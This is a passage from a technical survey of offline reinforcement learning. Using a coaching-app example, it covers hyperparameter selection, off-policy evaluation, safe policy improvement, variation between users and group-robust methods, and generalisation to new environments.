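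The paper calls PSPO "pessimism-free". The method is neutral about its models, but it discourages departures from familiar behaviour by penalising distance from a reference policy μ. The resulting policy chooses actions in proportion to μ(a) × exp(Q(a)/α), where α sets the strength of the penalty. If μ is the coaching app's behaviour policy, which called on 9% of occasions, setting α = 0.1 makes the app call on about 25% of days. An action that μ never takes keeps a probability of zero, however high its estimated value.

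### Learning policies that can still change

In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that offline training should prepare a policy to learn after deployment by preserving its ability to remember, explore and correct its mistakes. The policy can then learn through memory alone, as in NEUBAY, or by planning with new information or training the network further.

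Their main objection to strong pessimism is that it slows later learning. Suppose offline training leaves the app with a 0.1% chance of calling on any day. It would then make one call in a thousand days on average, leaving almost no data for further training on whether calls work. With a 10% chance, it would make a hundred calls in the same period. Training methods that only strengthen whatever the policy already does well may make rare actions even less likely.

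Ni and colleagues accept that some caution may still be necessary, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. They also acknowledge that most of the direct evidence for adaptation comes from very simple problems or from tasks modified to illustrate it. They propose testing a policy in a range of environments, running several episodes in each and letting the policy keep its memory from one episode to the next. The total reward would include early losses as well as later gains, and a score for each episode would show how quickly the policy improves.

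### The cost of adapting on live users

Failed trials matter more in an app or a hospital than in a benchmark because they affect people. If calls work only 30% of the time, the five-day trial leaves each user with 2.7 fewer successful days on average, or 27,000 fewer across 10,000 users. Much of this loss is avoidable if calls work equally well for everyone, since the first few dozen users would be enough to show how well they work. But NEUBAY's memory covers only one episode, so if each user's programme is a separate episode, every new user goes through the same trial.

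Separate trials make more sense when users differ. In the earlier example, half of all users responded to calls 90% of the time and the other half 20%. A five-day trial for each user would lead to success on about 71% of days, compared with 60% if the app always sent messages and 75% if it knew each user's type from the start.

The trial is also worth less when its harm is hard to undo. Suppose the first call has a 10% chance of making a user delete the app. Even if that user counts as zero successes, the trial averages 0.9 × 21.7, or 19.5 successes, against 18 for messages, so a neutral policy would still choose the trial. Many people would reject a medical treatment with a similar chance of permanent injury, even if it improved the average outcome.

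Learning also takes time. With the Beta(4, 3) posterior, the five-day trial is worthwhile only if the programme lasts at least ten days. Slow feedback has the same effect as a short programme, for example when the goal is weight loss and the result takes two months to appear. With a single irreversible treatment, the policy cannot adapt, so the neutral approach picks the option with the highest posterior mean.

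A wrong prior can waste even a long programme. Suppose that calls really work 30% of the time, and the app reverts to messages once its estimate for calls falls below 0.60. Starting from Beta(5, 2), this typically takes about three calls. An overconfident ensemble might behave like Beta(50, 20), which has the same mean but ten times the weight, and the switch would then typically take about 27 calls. At one call a day, a 30-day programme would be nearly over before the app reverted to messages.

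The true environment may also be missing from the posterior. If users enjoy the first few calls and then find them annoying, but every model in the posterior has a constant success rate, a successful first week will lead the policy to keep calling. It will revert only after enough failures have outweighed the early successes, and it will be unable to represent what changed.

More offline data reduce the influence of the prior. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under standard regularity conditions, the regret of Bayesian offline learning shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of records. No method can improve on that rate in general. But the result describes what happens as N grows, and with five calls the prior still strongly influences what the policy tries.

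*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* suggests adding an uncertainty penalty back to NEUBAY for safety-critical uses. A small penalty would discourage the riskiest trials, but a large one would stop the app from making even the first call, leaving it with nothing in memory to learn from.

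## Choosing the degree of caution without trying the policy out

Every method so far has a setting that controls how much it relies on the data, such as the weight of a penalty, the radius of an uncertainty set, the level of a risk measure, or the disagreement at which NEUBAY stops a simulation. In the coaching app, raising the penalty multiplier from 1 to 1.5 was enough to change the policy from phoning everybody to phoning nobody. People use offline learning because comparing policies on real users is expensive or dangerous, so they have to choose the setting using only the log, which they have already used for training.

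### What benchmark scores assume

In most benchmark papers, researchers avoid this problem by running their policies in the true environment. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023) gives CQL as an example. CQL's developers started from online algorithms that already had good settings for the same environments, then chose the step size by checking how well the finished policies performed there.

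A published score therefore shows roughly what a method achieves after unlimited trials. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, object that researchers tune their methods by different amounts and rarely report how much, so a higher score may reflect a longer search rather than a better algorithm. Researchers also often help methods with a learned transition model by giving them the true simulator's rule for when an episode ends.

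Jackson and colleagues propose a test with a limited number of trials. They fix one range of settings for all datasets, train 20 policies with random settings from that range, and repeatedly draw eight of them. A search procedure then tries the eight policies one episode at a time, and the score after each trial is the true average return of whichever policy looks best so far. Someone limited to ten trials can use the score after the tenth.

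None of the ten algorithms did well on all nine datasets. Outside simulated locomotion, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO ranked sixth or lower on every dataset and never beat plain imitation, however many trials the search had. More trials did not always help. On one Hopper dataset, some policies had a mediocre average return, but their best episodes scored higher than those of the consistently good policies, so early trials made the search more likely to pick a mediocre policy.

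### Estimating a return from another policy's data

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return from data collected by another policy. If the estimates were accurate, practitioners could train a policy for each degree of caution and keep the one with the highest estimate.

Importance sampling does this by reweighting recorded trajectories. For each step, it divides the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action by the behaviour policy's probability. The product of these ratios is the trajectory's weight, and the estimate is the average of weight times return. Suppose the app had called at random on one day in eleven, and the new policy would call on one day in five. A recorded message then has a ratio of 0.8/(10/11), or 0.88, and a recorded call has a ratio of 0.2/(1/11), or 2.2. A user who received a message, a call and a message has a weight of 0.88 × 2.2 × 0.88, or 1.70.

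This needs no transition model, but over many steps the weights become very uneven and a few users dominate the average. The effective sample size is the number of trajectories from the new policy that would give a similarly precise estimate. It is roughly the number of recorded trajectories divided by the mean squared weight. In the example, the mean squared ratio for one day is (10/11) × 0.88² + (1/11) × 2.2², or 1.144, so the mean squared weight after H days is 1.144^H. The table starts from 1,000 recorded users.

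| New policy | 1 day | 5 days | 10 days | 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always message | 909 | 621 | 386 | 57 |
| Call on 20% of days | 874 | 510 | 260 | 18 |
| Call on 50% of days | 331 | 4 | under 1 | under 1 |

Roughly doubling the share of calls leaves the equivalent of 18 users after a month. In practice, people calculate the effective sample size from the recorded weights w as (Σw)²/Σw², which can be far too high. For the last policy over five days, the true effective sample size is 4. But about 73% of such logs contain no user with four or more calls, and in those logs the formula typically gives about 38 because the largest weights are missing.

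Two common variants reduce the noise. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories, which adds a little bias. The per-decision version, described in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2023), weights each day's reward only by the ratios up to that day, so it offers no advantage if the only reward comes at the end, such as a patient's rating of a whole treatment.

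A fitted model avoids these products of ratios. We can simulate the new policy in a learned transition model, or learn its values directly with fitted Q-evaluation (FQE). FQE repeatedly fits Q(s, a) to the recorded reward plus γ times the average Q of the actions the new policy would take in the next state. The estimates are usually less noisy over long horizons, but they can be badly biased where the new policy reaches states or actions that the data doesn't cover. FQE also has its own hyperparameters to choose.

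Doubly robust estimators use the recorded outcomes to correct a fitted model. For a single decision, the estimate is the average over all records of

V̂(s) + ρ × (r − Q̂(s, a)),

where ρ is the importance ratio, Q̂ is the fitted value of the recorded action, and V̂ is the fitted value of following the new policy. If Q̂ is right, the corrections average to zero. If the ratios are right, the corrections remove the error in Q̂ on average. Over several steps, the corrected estimate for the next state enters in place of the fitted one, so the ratios multiply again. They now multiply prediction errors instead of whole returns, which reduces the noise if the model is good.

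For the policy "always call", suppose Q̂ is the posterior mean of 0.714. The ratio is 11 for the five calls and 0 for the messages, so the correction is 11 × (4 − 5 × 0.714)/55, or 0.086. The estimate is therefore 0.80, the observed success rate of the five calls. The correction protects against a bad model, but here it also cancels the effect of the prior, which had lowered the estimate because there were only five calls.

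### Choosing is as hard as estimating

Liu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, picking the best policy is no easier than estimating every policy's return, even though only the ranking matters. Someone with a reliable selection method could use it to estimate a policy's return. They would apply the method to the policy and an alternative with a known payoff, then raise the payoff if the method picked the policy and lower it otherwise. After a few rounds, the payoff would be close to the policy's return.

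Selection is therefore as hard as off-policy evaluation in the worst case. With A actions, H steps and an allowed error of ε, any method needs at least on the order of A^(H−1)/ε² trajectories in some environments. For two actions and thirty daily steps, A^(H−1) alone exceeds 500 million.

Real problems may be easier, but the experiments are not encouraging. Liu and colleagues took a million recorded transitions from each of two Atari games, used half to train CQL policies with different settings, and used the other half to choose among them. Neither FQE nor their own method, IBES, consistently beat a random choice. IBES picks the candidate whose estimated values come closest to satisfying the Bellman equation, and it can go wrong when no candidate's values are nearly correct. For example, values that are all 100 times too large rank the actions perfectly but violate the equation badly.

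Results were better on simple control tasks, where using FQE to shortlist ten policies and IBES to choose among them worked consistently well. An early study, *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), also reported a strong strategy for several challenging tasks, although Fellows and colleagues point out that the strategy needed online tuning of FQE's own settings.

*User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that nobody can realistically tune how closely a policy should follow past behaviour, because doing so requires knowing where the evaluation method stops being trustworthy. It proposes letting the person running the system adjust this setting after deployment. That could work for a machine that responds within minutes, but it is less useful when results take months.

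### Splitting the data more than once

To choose a setting offline, researchers commonly train on one part of the data and evaluate on the rest. If good outcomes are rare, the result depends heavily on how the split divides them. For example, if a log contains four excellent trajectories, a random split into halves puts all four in the same half about 12% of the time. Then either the training half has no excellent behaviour to learn from, or the validation half has none to help identify a good policy.

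Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data*, prove that in some environments a single split has a substantial chance of selecting a poor algorithm, while averaging over more and more splits eventually selects the best one. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. Divide the trajectories at random into two equal halves.
2. Train every candidate, meaning an algorithm with particular settings, on one half and estimate its return on the other.
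3. Repeat with new random halves, usually five times in all, and average each candidate's estimates.
4. Retrain the candidate with the highest average on the whole dataset.

Ordinary five-fold cross-validation leaves only a fifth of the data for each evaluation, which is often too little for off-policy evaluation. With only one validation trajectory, for example, weighted importance sampling divides that trajectory's weight by itself and returns the recorded outcome, whatever the new policy is.

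The table shows the true average return of the selected candidate after retraining. Nie and colleagues used weighted importance sampling for sepsis and tutoring, and FQE for the robots.

| Task | Five random splits | Two random splits | Five-fold cross-validation | Best candidate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis, 200 patients | −7.85 | −13.01 | −20.32 | −1.94 |
| Sepsis with hidden information, 1,000 patients | 6.75 | 2.40 | −1.92 | 7.86 |
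| Tutoring, 200 students | 1.38 | 1.30 | 1.19 | 1.43 |
| Robot arm, Can-Paired task | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Robot arm, Transport task | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Hopper, medium and expert data | 3,658 | 3,481 | 2,530 | 3,658 |

Using five splits gave the best results on every task in the table, sometimes by a wide margin. But with 200 sepsis patients, the selected policy still performed well below the best candidate. The advantage over a single split shrank as the number of patients rose to 5,000. All of these policies ran in simulators, although the tutoring simulator drew on an online study with about 200 children.

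Splitting the data repeatedly reduces the effect of chance in any one split, but it can't correct a biased evaluation method or an unrepresentative set of patients. Retraining on all the data improved most policies, especially when data were scarce. However, it leaves no unseen data for evaluating the final policy, so the pipeline selects a policy without reliably estimating its return.

### Keeping each user on one side of the split

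In the sepsis task, each trajectory belongs to one patient, so no patient appears in both halves. But an app's log may contain many days or several programmes for each user. If the policy is meant for new users, all of a user's records have to go in the same half.

Take the earlier population in which half of all users respond well to calls and the other half respond badly. If the data are split by day, the policy is trained on some of each user's days and can learn whom to call, so it would succeed about 75% of the time on those users' remaining days. But it has no data on new users, and if it calls them by default, it will succeed only 55% of the time. A split by user gives this lower figure. A split by day also favours settings that let the policy memorise individuals.

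The right train-test split matches the planned deployment. If the app will serve the same users next month, it makes sense to train on earlier months and test on later ones.

In the app's actual log, one user received all five calls, so any split by user puts all the calls in the same half. Either the training half has no calls to learn from, or the test half has none for checking the result, however many times the split is repeated.

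### Tuning against the model's own errors

Fellows and colleagues tune everything offline in two stages. The first chooses the settings of the ensemble by means of the posterior information loss (PIL), the average KL divergence between the true environment's predictions and those of models drawn from the posterior. For Gaussian models, the PIL is the sum of two parts:

squared error of the average prediction + variance between the models' predictions,

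with both parts divided by twice the noise variance. The recorded outcomes give an estimate of the first part, and the ensemble's disagreement gives the second. The method looks for settings that make the sum small and the two parts roughly equal. If the error is much larger than the variance, the ensemble is overconfident. Unlike a rank correlation between disagreement and error, this check would reveal an ensemble whose uncertainty estimates were all ten times too small.

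The second stage chooses the settings for policy training. It simulates each candidate policy in models drawn from the ensemble and keeps the one with the highest median return. SOReL applies both stages to a Bayesian policy with memory, and TOReL uses them to tune existing algorithms such as MOPO and MOReL.

The PIL also gives a bound on regret:

regret ≤ 2R_max × √(1 − exp(−PIL/(1 − γ))),

where R_max is the largest possible regret and the PIL is the highest that any policy would produce. With γ = 0.99, the bound is informative only if the PIL is below about 0.003. A more serious problem is that the bound depends on errors in states that any policy might visit, while the offline estimate measures errors in recorded states. Fellows and colleagues expect the ensemble's variance to rise where data are missing, but that warning fails if all the models make the same mistake.

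SOReL's predicted returns were much more accurate than FQE's. On Hopper, the average error was 70 for SOReL and 550 for FQE. On HalfCheetah, it was 120 for SOReL and 470 for FQE, counting only dataset sizes at which the two parts of the PIL were well matched. With small HalfCheetah datasets, the predicted range was wide and the two parts did not match, correctly indicating that the policy should not be deployed. But Fellows and colleagues collected these datasets themselves to cover a broad range of behaviour, so the results are little evidence of how accurate SOReL's predictions would be with narrow logs of ordinary practice.

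On five standard D4RL datasets, the settings TOReL chose did at least as well as those chosen by FQE and three other off-policy estimators. On four tasks, a search in the true environment needed 5,000 to 36,000 samples to match TOReL. However, TOReL's predictions had a strong, statistically significant correlation with true returns on only 18 of 28 tuning tasks.

### Averaging over several simulators

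Algorithms that keep learning after deployment also need settings, such as how much to explore. *No More Pesky Hyperparameters* (Wang, Sakhadeo and colleagues, 2022) fits a model to the log, runs the learning algorithm in that model with different settings, and picks a promising one. The choice depends on a single model, which may be wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead resamples the data many times, fits a simulator to each sample, and chooses the algorithm with the best average result.

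In the coaching app, this changes which policy looks best. In a single simulator where calls succeed at the posterior mean rate of 0.71, "always call" gives 21.4 successes in 30 days, and the five-day trial from the previous section gives 21.0. The trial looks worse because the simulator treats the success rate of calls as known. Averaged over many simulators with rates drawn from the posterior, the trial does better than "always call", with 21.7 successes.

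Guo and colleagues prove a similar result for problems with two actions and normally distributed rewards. Exploring too little makes regret grow as a power of the number of rounds, while exploring too much increases regret but keeps its growth logarithmic. Over a long enough deployment, averaging over simulators never selects less exploration than using one. In simulations with 25 offline records and 5,000 rounds, averaging lowered the mean regret and cut its variance by about half or more for both algorithms tested.

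More generally, averaging lowers the ranking of a candidate that loses more from a simulator error in one direction than it gains from an equal error in the other. This acts somewhat like a penalty for fragility, although the criterion is risk-neutral.

The gains in robotics were smaller. The task was to choose the reward weights for training Hopper and Walker2d, using 20, 80 or 320 recorded episodes. Averaging over twelve simulators raised the mean success score in all six cases, by 0.005 to 0.023, but only three of these increases were statistically significant. The clearest benefit was avoiding bad choices. For Hopper with 20 episodes, the 10th percentile of the score rose from 0.76 to 0.93.

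These simulators had the correct physics except for three unknown numbers for mass, friction and damping, and nobody has such a simulator for people. In *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024) warn that a user model trained on one policy's data often fails to predict how people respond to another policy, and they train theirs on data from several policies. For an app meant for new users, developers would also have to resample whole users, because resampling days would leave out the differences between people.

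### Deploying only when the evidence is strong enough

The best candidate can still be worse than the behaviour policy currently in use. Safe policy improvement therefore deploys the candidate only if a lower confidence bound on its return is higher than the behaviour policy's return. With a valid 95% bound and a single candidate, the chance of switching to a worse policy is at most 5%.

Small datasets rarely pass this test. Suppose calls really work 80% of the time and messages 60%, so the app's behaviour policy succeeds on about 62% of days. Suppose also that we know the 62% figure and are considering a switch to "always call".

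| Recorded calls | Successes needed to pass | Chance of passing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Cannot pass | 0% |
| 10 | 10 | 11% |
| 20 | 17 | 41% |
| 50 | 37 | 89% |

Even five successes in five calls give a lower bound of only 0.55. The app calls on one occasion in eleven, so it would need 550 records to collect 50 calls. If calls worked 65% of the time, a smaller but real improvement, a sample of 50 calls would pass the test only 12% of the time. These figures assume that calls are independent, but repeated calls to the same person are not. For a policy that runs over many days, the effective sample size matters more than the number of users. In the earlier example, 1,000 users gave an effective sample size of only 18 for a month in which the app called about twice as often.

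Testing many candidates weakens the guarantee. If twenty policies are no better than current practice and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. One solution is to choose a candidate using data from some users and test only that candidate on data from the others. But retraining the chosen policy on all the data, as Nie and colleagues recommend, would produce a different policy that has not passed the test.

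A lower bound may also rank candidates poorly. In the sepsis task with 1,000 patients, Nie and colleagues found that choosing the candidate with the highest bootstrap lower bound led to poor policies, perhaps because the bound was too conservative. Ranking by a lower bound may favour policies whose returns are easy to estimate, which tend to be those closest to past behaviour.

If a policy fails the test, the app's owners can keep the current policy and collect more informative data. Calling at random on one day in four instead of one in eleven would produce 50 calls in about 200 user-days.

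## How the number of users in the data limits generalisation

The coaching app's 200 user-days, which include 50 calls, could come from 200 users observed for one day each or from five users observed for 40 days each. The number of calls is the same in both cases, but how much we can learn about calling a new user differs greatly.

### Users as draws from a population

A contextual MDP consists of a set of contexts, a probability distribution over them, and an MDP M_c for each context c. The MDPs share their states and actions, but can differ in their transition models, rewards and initial states. In the app, a context is a user and the distribution describes the population that users come from. The usual goal is the policy with the highest average return across that population,

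max_π E_c[ J(π, M_c) ],

using data from n users drawn from it. Zero-shot generalisation means doing well in environments that contributed no training data, such as new users.

How well any policy can do depends on what it observes about the context. In the earlier population, half the users respond to calls 90% of the time and the other half 20%. A policy that observes each user's type does better than one that has to infer it from a trial, and both do better than a policy that treats all users alike.

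### Why more records per user are not enough

Let θᵢ be user i's true success rate for calls, μ the population mean, and τ² the variance of θ between users. The app makes m calls to each of n users, and ȳᵢ is the share of calls to user i that succeed. Then

ȳᵢ = μ + (θᵢ − μ) + (ȳᵢ − θᵢ).

The difference θᵢ − μ, between this user and the average user, has variance τ². The difference ȳᵢ − θᵢ comes from luck in the m calls. Its variance is σ²/m, where σ² is the average of θ(1 − θ) across users. The two differences are uncorrelated, because luck averages out to zero whatever the user's true rate. Averaging ȳᵢ over n independent users divides both variances by n, so

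variance of the estimated mean = τ²/n + σ²/(nm).

More calls to the same users shrink only the within-user term, σ²/(nm). The between-user term, τ²/n, stays the same even if m is infinite.

In the half-and-half population, μ is 0.55, τ² is 0.1225 and σ² is 0.125.

| Users | Calls to each | Between-user term | Within-user term | Standard deviation of the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 0.1225 | 0.0250 | 0.38 |
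| 1 | 500 | 0.1225 | 0.0003 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.0245 | 0.0025 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.07 |

Making a hundred times more calls to one user barely improves the estimate. Even unlimited calls to that user would give only about as much information as one call to each of two people. Fifty calls spread across five users give about as much information as one call to each of nine people.

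Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the app's owners know that there are two types of user but not how common each is, and consider every share of responders equally likely. Before any calls, the predicted success rate for a new user is 0.55. Four successes in five calls to one user make it 98% likely that this user is a responder, and raise the prediction for the next user to 0.662. Another 500 calls to the same user would settle that user's type but raise the prediction for the next user only to 0.667.

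The problem is much milder if users are similar. With a mean of 0.7 and a between-user standard deviation of 0.1, unlimited calls to one user would estimate the mean about as precisely as 21 calls to different users. But a log from a single user can't show how much users differ. A log with one call per user can't either, because a success-or-failure outcome has variance μ(1 − μ) regardless of how much of that variance comes from differences between users. Estimating the between-user variance τ² takes at least two calls to each of several users, since τ² is the covariance between two calls to the same user.

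Recruiting a user may also cost more than making another call. If recruiting one user costs as much as R calls, making m = √(R × σ²/τ²) calls per user gives the most precise estimate of the mean for a fixed budget. With R = 20, that is four or five calls per user in the half-and-half population.

The same formula applies to a whole policy if θᵢ is the policy's expected return for user i and each record is one complete programme under that policy. If the data come from another policy, the within-user term is usually larger, but the between-user term is still the variance of θᵢ across users divided by n.

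### Cautious about models, reckless about users

The risk measures discussed earlier, including CVaR (the average of the worst fraction of outcomes), were applied to plausible models of one environment. With many users, CVaR can be applied either to plausible models of the population or to the users within it. CVaR over models measures how low the population's average success rate could be, given the data. CVaR over users measures the average success rate among the worst-served users, using the best estimate of the population. As the number of users grows, the spread of plausible averages shrinks towards zero, but the differences between users remain.

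The next table compares two logs in which calls have the same mean success rate. In the first log, the app has made five calls, but its owners know that all users respond to calls alike. In the second, the app has made 10,000 calls to 2,000 users, of whom 73% respond 90% of the time and 27% respond 20% of the time. Messages work equally well for everyone, and their record is the original 30 successes in 50. Both CVaRs are at the 5% level.

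| Option | Mean | CVaR over models | CVaR over users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calls, five records, users alike | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Calls, 10,000 records, users differ | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Messages | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

A policy that is cautious about models sends messages when it has only five records of calls. With 10,000 records, it calls everybody, including the 27% for whom calls nearly always fail. A policy that is cautious about users calls people on the evidence of five records but sends messages when it has 10,000. Being cautious about models therefore doesn't make a policy cautious about users, or vice versa.

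More data cannot remove the differences between users, but a policy that responds to those differences can reduce the harm they cause. In the second log, a policy that uses a five-day trial for each user would succeed on about 79% of days overall and on 51% of days for users who respond badly to calls. Because of the trial, those users would still do slightly worse than with messages alone.

CVaR over users is also hard to estimate. Suppose every user had a true success rate of 0.60 and five records. By chance alone, the worst 5% of users would have an observed average of 0.16, so a rule based on raw averages would wrongly identify a badly served minority. With 50 records each, the figure would be about 0.46. More records per user therefore help with estimating CVaR, although they did little for the estimate of the mean.

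### Optimising for the worst group

If the log records which clinic, hospital or age band each user belongs to, the tail can be estimated by group instead of by person. A group-robust MDP chooses the policy with the highest return in its worst-performing group, regardless of group size. If calls work 20% of the time for 1% of users and 90% for the rest, the worst-group value of calling everybody is 0.20, while CVaR over users at the 5% level is 0.76. The worst-group rule makes sense if each group has a claim to a decent result, but a few unusual cases can determine the policy for everyone.

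Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sequential Decisions from Multiple Sources via Group-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, develop an offline algorithm for this problem, GR-PEVI. Each group, or source, has its own linear MDP, and all the sources share the same d features. The algorithm works backwards from the last step:

1. For each source, estimate how much each feature contributes to the reward plus later value, using only that source's records.
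2. For each feature, keep the lowest contribution found in any source.
3. Subtract a penalty based on the source with the least information about that feature.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest resulting value.

Like rectangularity in the robust MDPs described earlier, taking the minimum separately for each feature makes the recursion possible but can give an overly pessimistic estimate. Suppose users at one clinic answer 90% of calls and exercise after half of those they answer, while users at another answer half of their calls and exercise after 90% of those. At both clinics, 45% of calls lead to exercise. If answering and exercising depend on separate features, the algorithm combines the lower rate for each and estimates 25%, which is a valid lower bound for both clinics but well below their actual rate.

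The bound on the algorithm's loss shrinks as 1/√N_min, where N_min is the number of trajectories from the smallest source. One clinic with 100 patients can therefore keep the bound loose even when other clinics have thousands. Xu and colleagues also analyse pooling similar sources. Pooling the small clinic with one that has 2,000 patients cuts the statistical part of its error by a factor of about 4.6, but adds a term to the bound for the differences between the two clinics. Treating every user as a separate group would make N_min very small, so the algorithm suits a few large groups better than many individuals.

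One of their simulations shows that robustness to differences between sources does not replace caution about small samples. An action succeeded 85% of the time in three sources but only 45% in a fourth, and each source had just ten records of it. Ten lucky records in the fourth source could hide the weakness that taking the minimum over sources was meant to catch. Without a penalty, the error stopped falling even as the data on the other actions grew to tens of thousands of records, whereas with a large enough penalty it kept falling at close to the predicted rate.

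Xu and colleagues also applied the algorithm to the records of 5,700 people with multiple sclerosis. The three sources were the patients at a health system in Pittsburgh, the younger half of the patients at another in Boston, and the older half of the Boston patients. Every six months for two years, the policy chose between no disease-modifying drug, a standard one and a high-efficacy one. The reward was higher when patients reported less disability, and the maximum total reward was 4.

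| Policy | Estimated return in its worst source | Change from recorded care, by source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GR-PEVI | 3.20 | +3.0%, +2.0%, +3.8% |
| Average of the sources' value estimates | 3.15 | −1.1%, +2.7%, +3.1% |
| All records pooled | 3.02 | −3.1%, −3.3%, −3.4% |

Ignoring the sources gave a policy with lower estimated returns than the doctors' own decisions in all three. The advantage over averaging is small, since a difference of 0.05 corresponds to a tenth of a point on the nine-level disability scale, sustained for two years. The figures are also off-policy estimates that depend on truncated weights, and truncation reduces noise but can introduce bias. The test patients came from the same three sources as the training patients. The study therefore measures performance for new patients at hospitals already in the data, and its sample size for generalising to a new hospital is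 at most three.

### A guarantee for environments outside the data

*Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theorem for policies that face new environments. The dataset contains K trajectories from each of n environments drawn independently from a population. The goal is a single policy that depends only on the current state and has a high average return across the population.

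If the records in a merged dataset don't show which environment they came from, the dataset looks exactly like data from one average MDP. For each action, this MDP weights each environment by how often its data contain that action. The optimal policy for the average MDP can perform poorly across the population of environments.

Suppose the app's coaches already know whom to call. They call responders on 45% of days and everyone else on 5%. Across the merged log, calls succeed 83% of the time, because most calls went to people who like them. The app would conclude that calls beat messages, although calling everyone would succeed only 55% of the time. With user labels, the app can estimate each user's success rate and average the rates, which gives the correct 55%.

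Wang and colleagues propose two algorithms that use the labels. PERM (pessimistic empirical risk minimisation) calculates each candidate policy's penalised value in each environment, using only that environment's data, and picks the policy with the highest average. PERM needs a separate model or value function for every environment, so the second algorithm, PPPO (pessimistic proximal policy optimisation), goes through the environments one at a time. After each, it multiplies the policy's probability of every action by exp(α × the action's penalised value) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. It returns one of the n resulting policies at random.

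For PERM, the loss relative to the best single policy is, with high probability, at most

7√(2 ln(6𝒩/δ)/n) + (2/n) Σᵢ (total penalty along the best policy's path in environment i).

𝒩 measures how many meaningfully different policies the algorithm can choose from, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The first part, the environment term, shrinks only as the number of environments grows. A refined version also contains the variance of returns between environments, so it disappears when there is only one environment. The second part, the coverage term, is the penalty in Jin and colleagues' theorem for a single MDP, averaged over environments. It is small if each environment's data contain the actions the best policy would take there.

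If the data cover every environment well, the two terms shrink as 1/√n and 1/√K. This resembles the variance formula, except that there, more users also reduced the within-user term, because random errors cancelled out across users. Penalties don't cancel, because each one lowers the estimate. With five calls to each of 1,000 users, a penalty from Hoeffding's inequality is 0.61 for each user and therefore 0.61 on average. Yet random variation in those 5,000 calls would typically shift the average success rate by only about 0.005. For data with many users and few records each, separate penalties are far more cautious than the average requires. Wang and colleagues also prove versions of their bounds for data merged into fewer, larger environments, mainly to avoid maintaining thousands of models.

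For the eight-state app and a thirty-day programme, the environment term in PPPO's bound falls to 10% of the maximum return at about 6,900 users. Reducing the coverage term to the same level takes about 11 billion programmes from each user, ignoring constants and logarithms. Like the earlier theorems, the bound is useful for showing which quantities matter rather than for its numerical values.

### More environments or more records

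Video games with computer-generated levels make it possible to vary the number of environments while holding everything else fixed. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 such games, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They trained online agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game, for 200 million steps each time, and tested them on new levels. When there were few training levels, the agents did much better on those levels than on new ones, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. The agents could practise on each training level repeatedly, so it was the number of levels that limited how well they did on new ones.

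Mediratta, You and colleagues repeated the test with fixed datasets in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Each standard dataset contained a million recorded steps from 200 levels of a game, and the test used 100 new levels. They compared plain imitation of the recorded actions with three offline reinforcement learning methods, including CQL, and two methods based on sequence models.

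Imitation did best of the offline methods on both training and new levels, but all of them did worse than online training. Imitation's lead was expected with expert data, but it also did better on new levels when half the data came from a player only half as good as the expert, where offline reinforcement learning normally has the advantage. To check their implementations, Mediratta and colleagues trained and tested the methods on a single level with the same kind of mixed data, and offline reinforcement learning matched or beat imitation in most games. The offline reinforcement learning methods therefore worked as expected in one environment but lost their advantage over imitation when there were many.

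Increasing the number of training levels considerably improved the performance of all the offline methods on new levels, while adding more data from the same levels did not. The variance formula predicts this pattern when the between-user term dominates. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site where each environment is a different instruction, imitating human shoppers again did better than two offline methods. But imitation depends on a competent example, and the app's behaviour policy, which called on 5 of 55 occasions for no recorded reason, is a poor one.

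Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, examined the same question for teams of cooperating programs. A task might be a warehouse with a particular layout and number of robots. They trained the programs on one to ten tasks, depending on the environment, and tested them on tasks that differed systematically, for example in the number of robots.

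| Environment | Most training tasks | Best gain on new tasks over training on one task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse robots (RWARE) | 8 | 5.4 times |
| Combat (SMAX) | 5 | 3.2 times |
| Connecting points on a grid (Connector) | 10 | 2.9 times |
| Foraging (LBF) | 5 | 1.3 times |

The average gain was 3.2 times. Each added task brought its own records, so this comparison does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Hidaoui and colleagues tested the two separately in only one of the four environments, the warehouse. With the tasks fixed, adding more recorded steps improved performance on the training tasks, but performance on new ones levelled off. They also found that larger networks helped on new tasks. Unlike in Procgen, offline reinforcement learning beat imitation, and they report the clearest advantage with mixed-quality data. In the foraging environment, where most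 of the data came from experts, CQL got worse as they added tasks.

Their theoretical explanation uses distance instead of random sampling. Suppose that a policy's return changes by at most L times the distance between two tasks. Then its loss on a new task is at most

loss on the training tasks + 2L × distance to the nearest training task.

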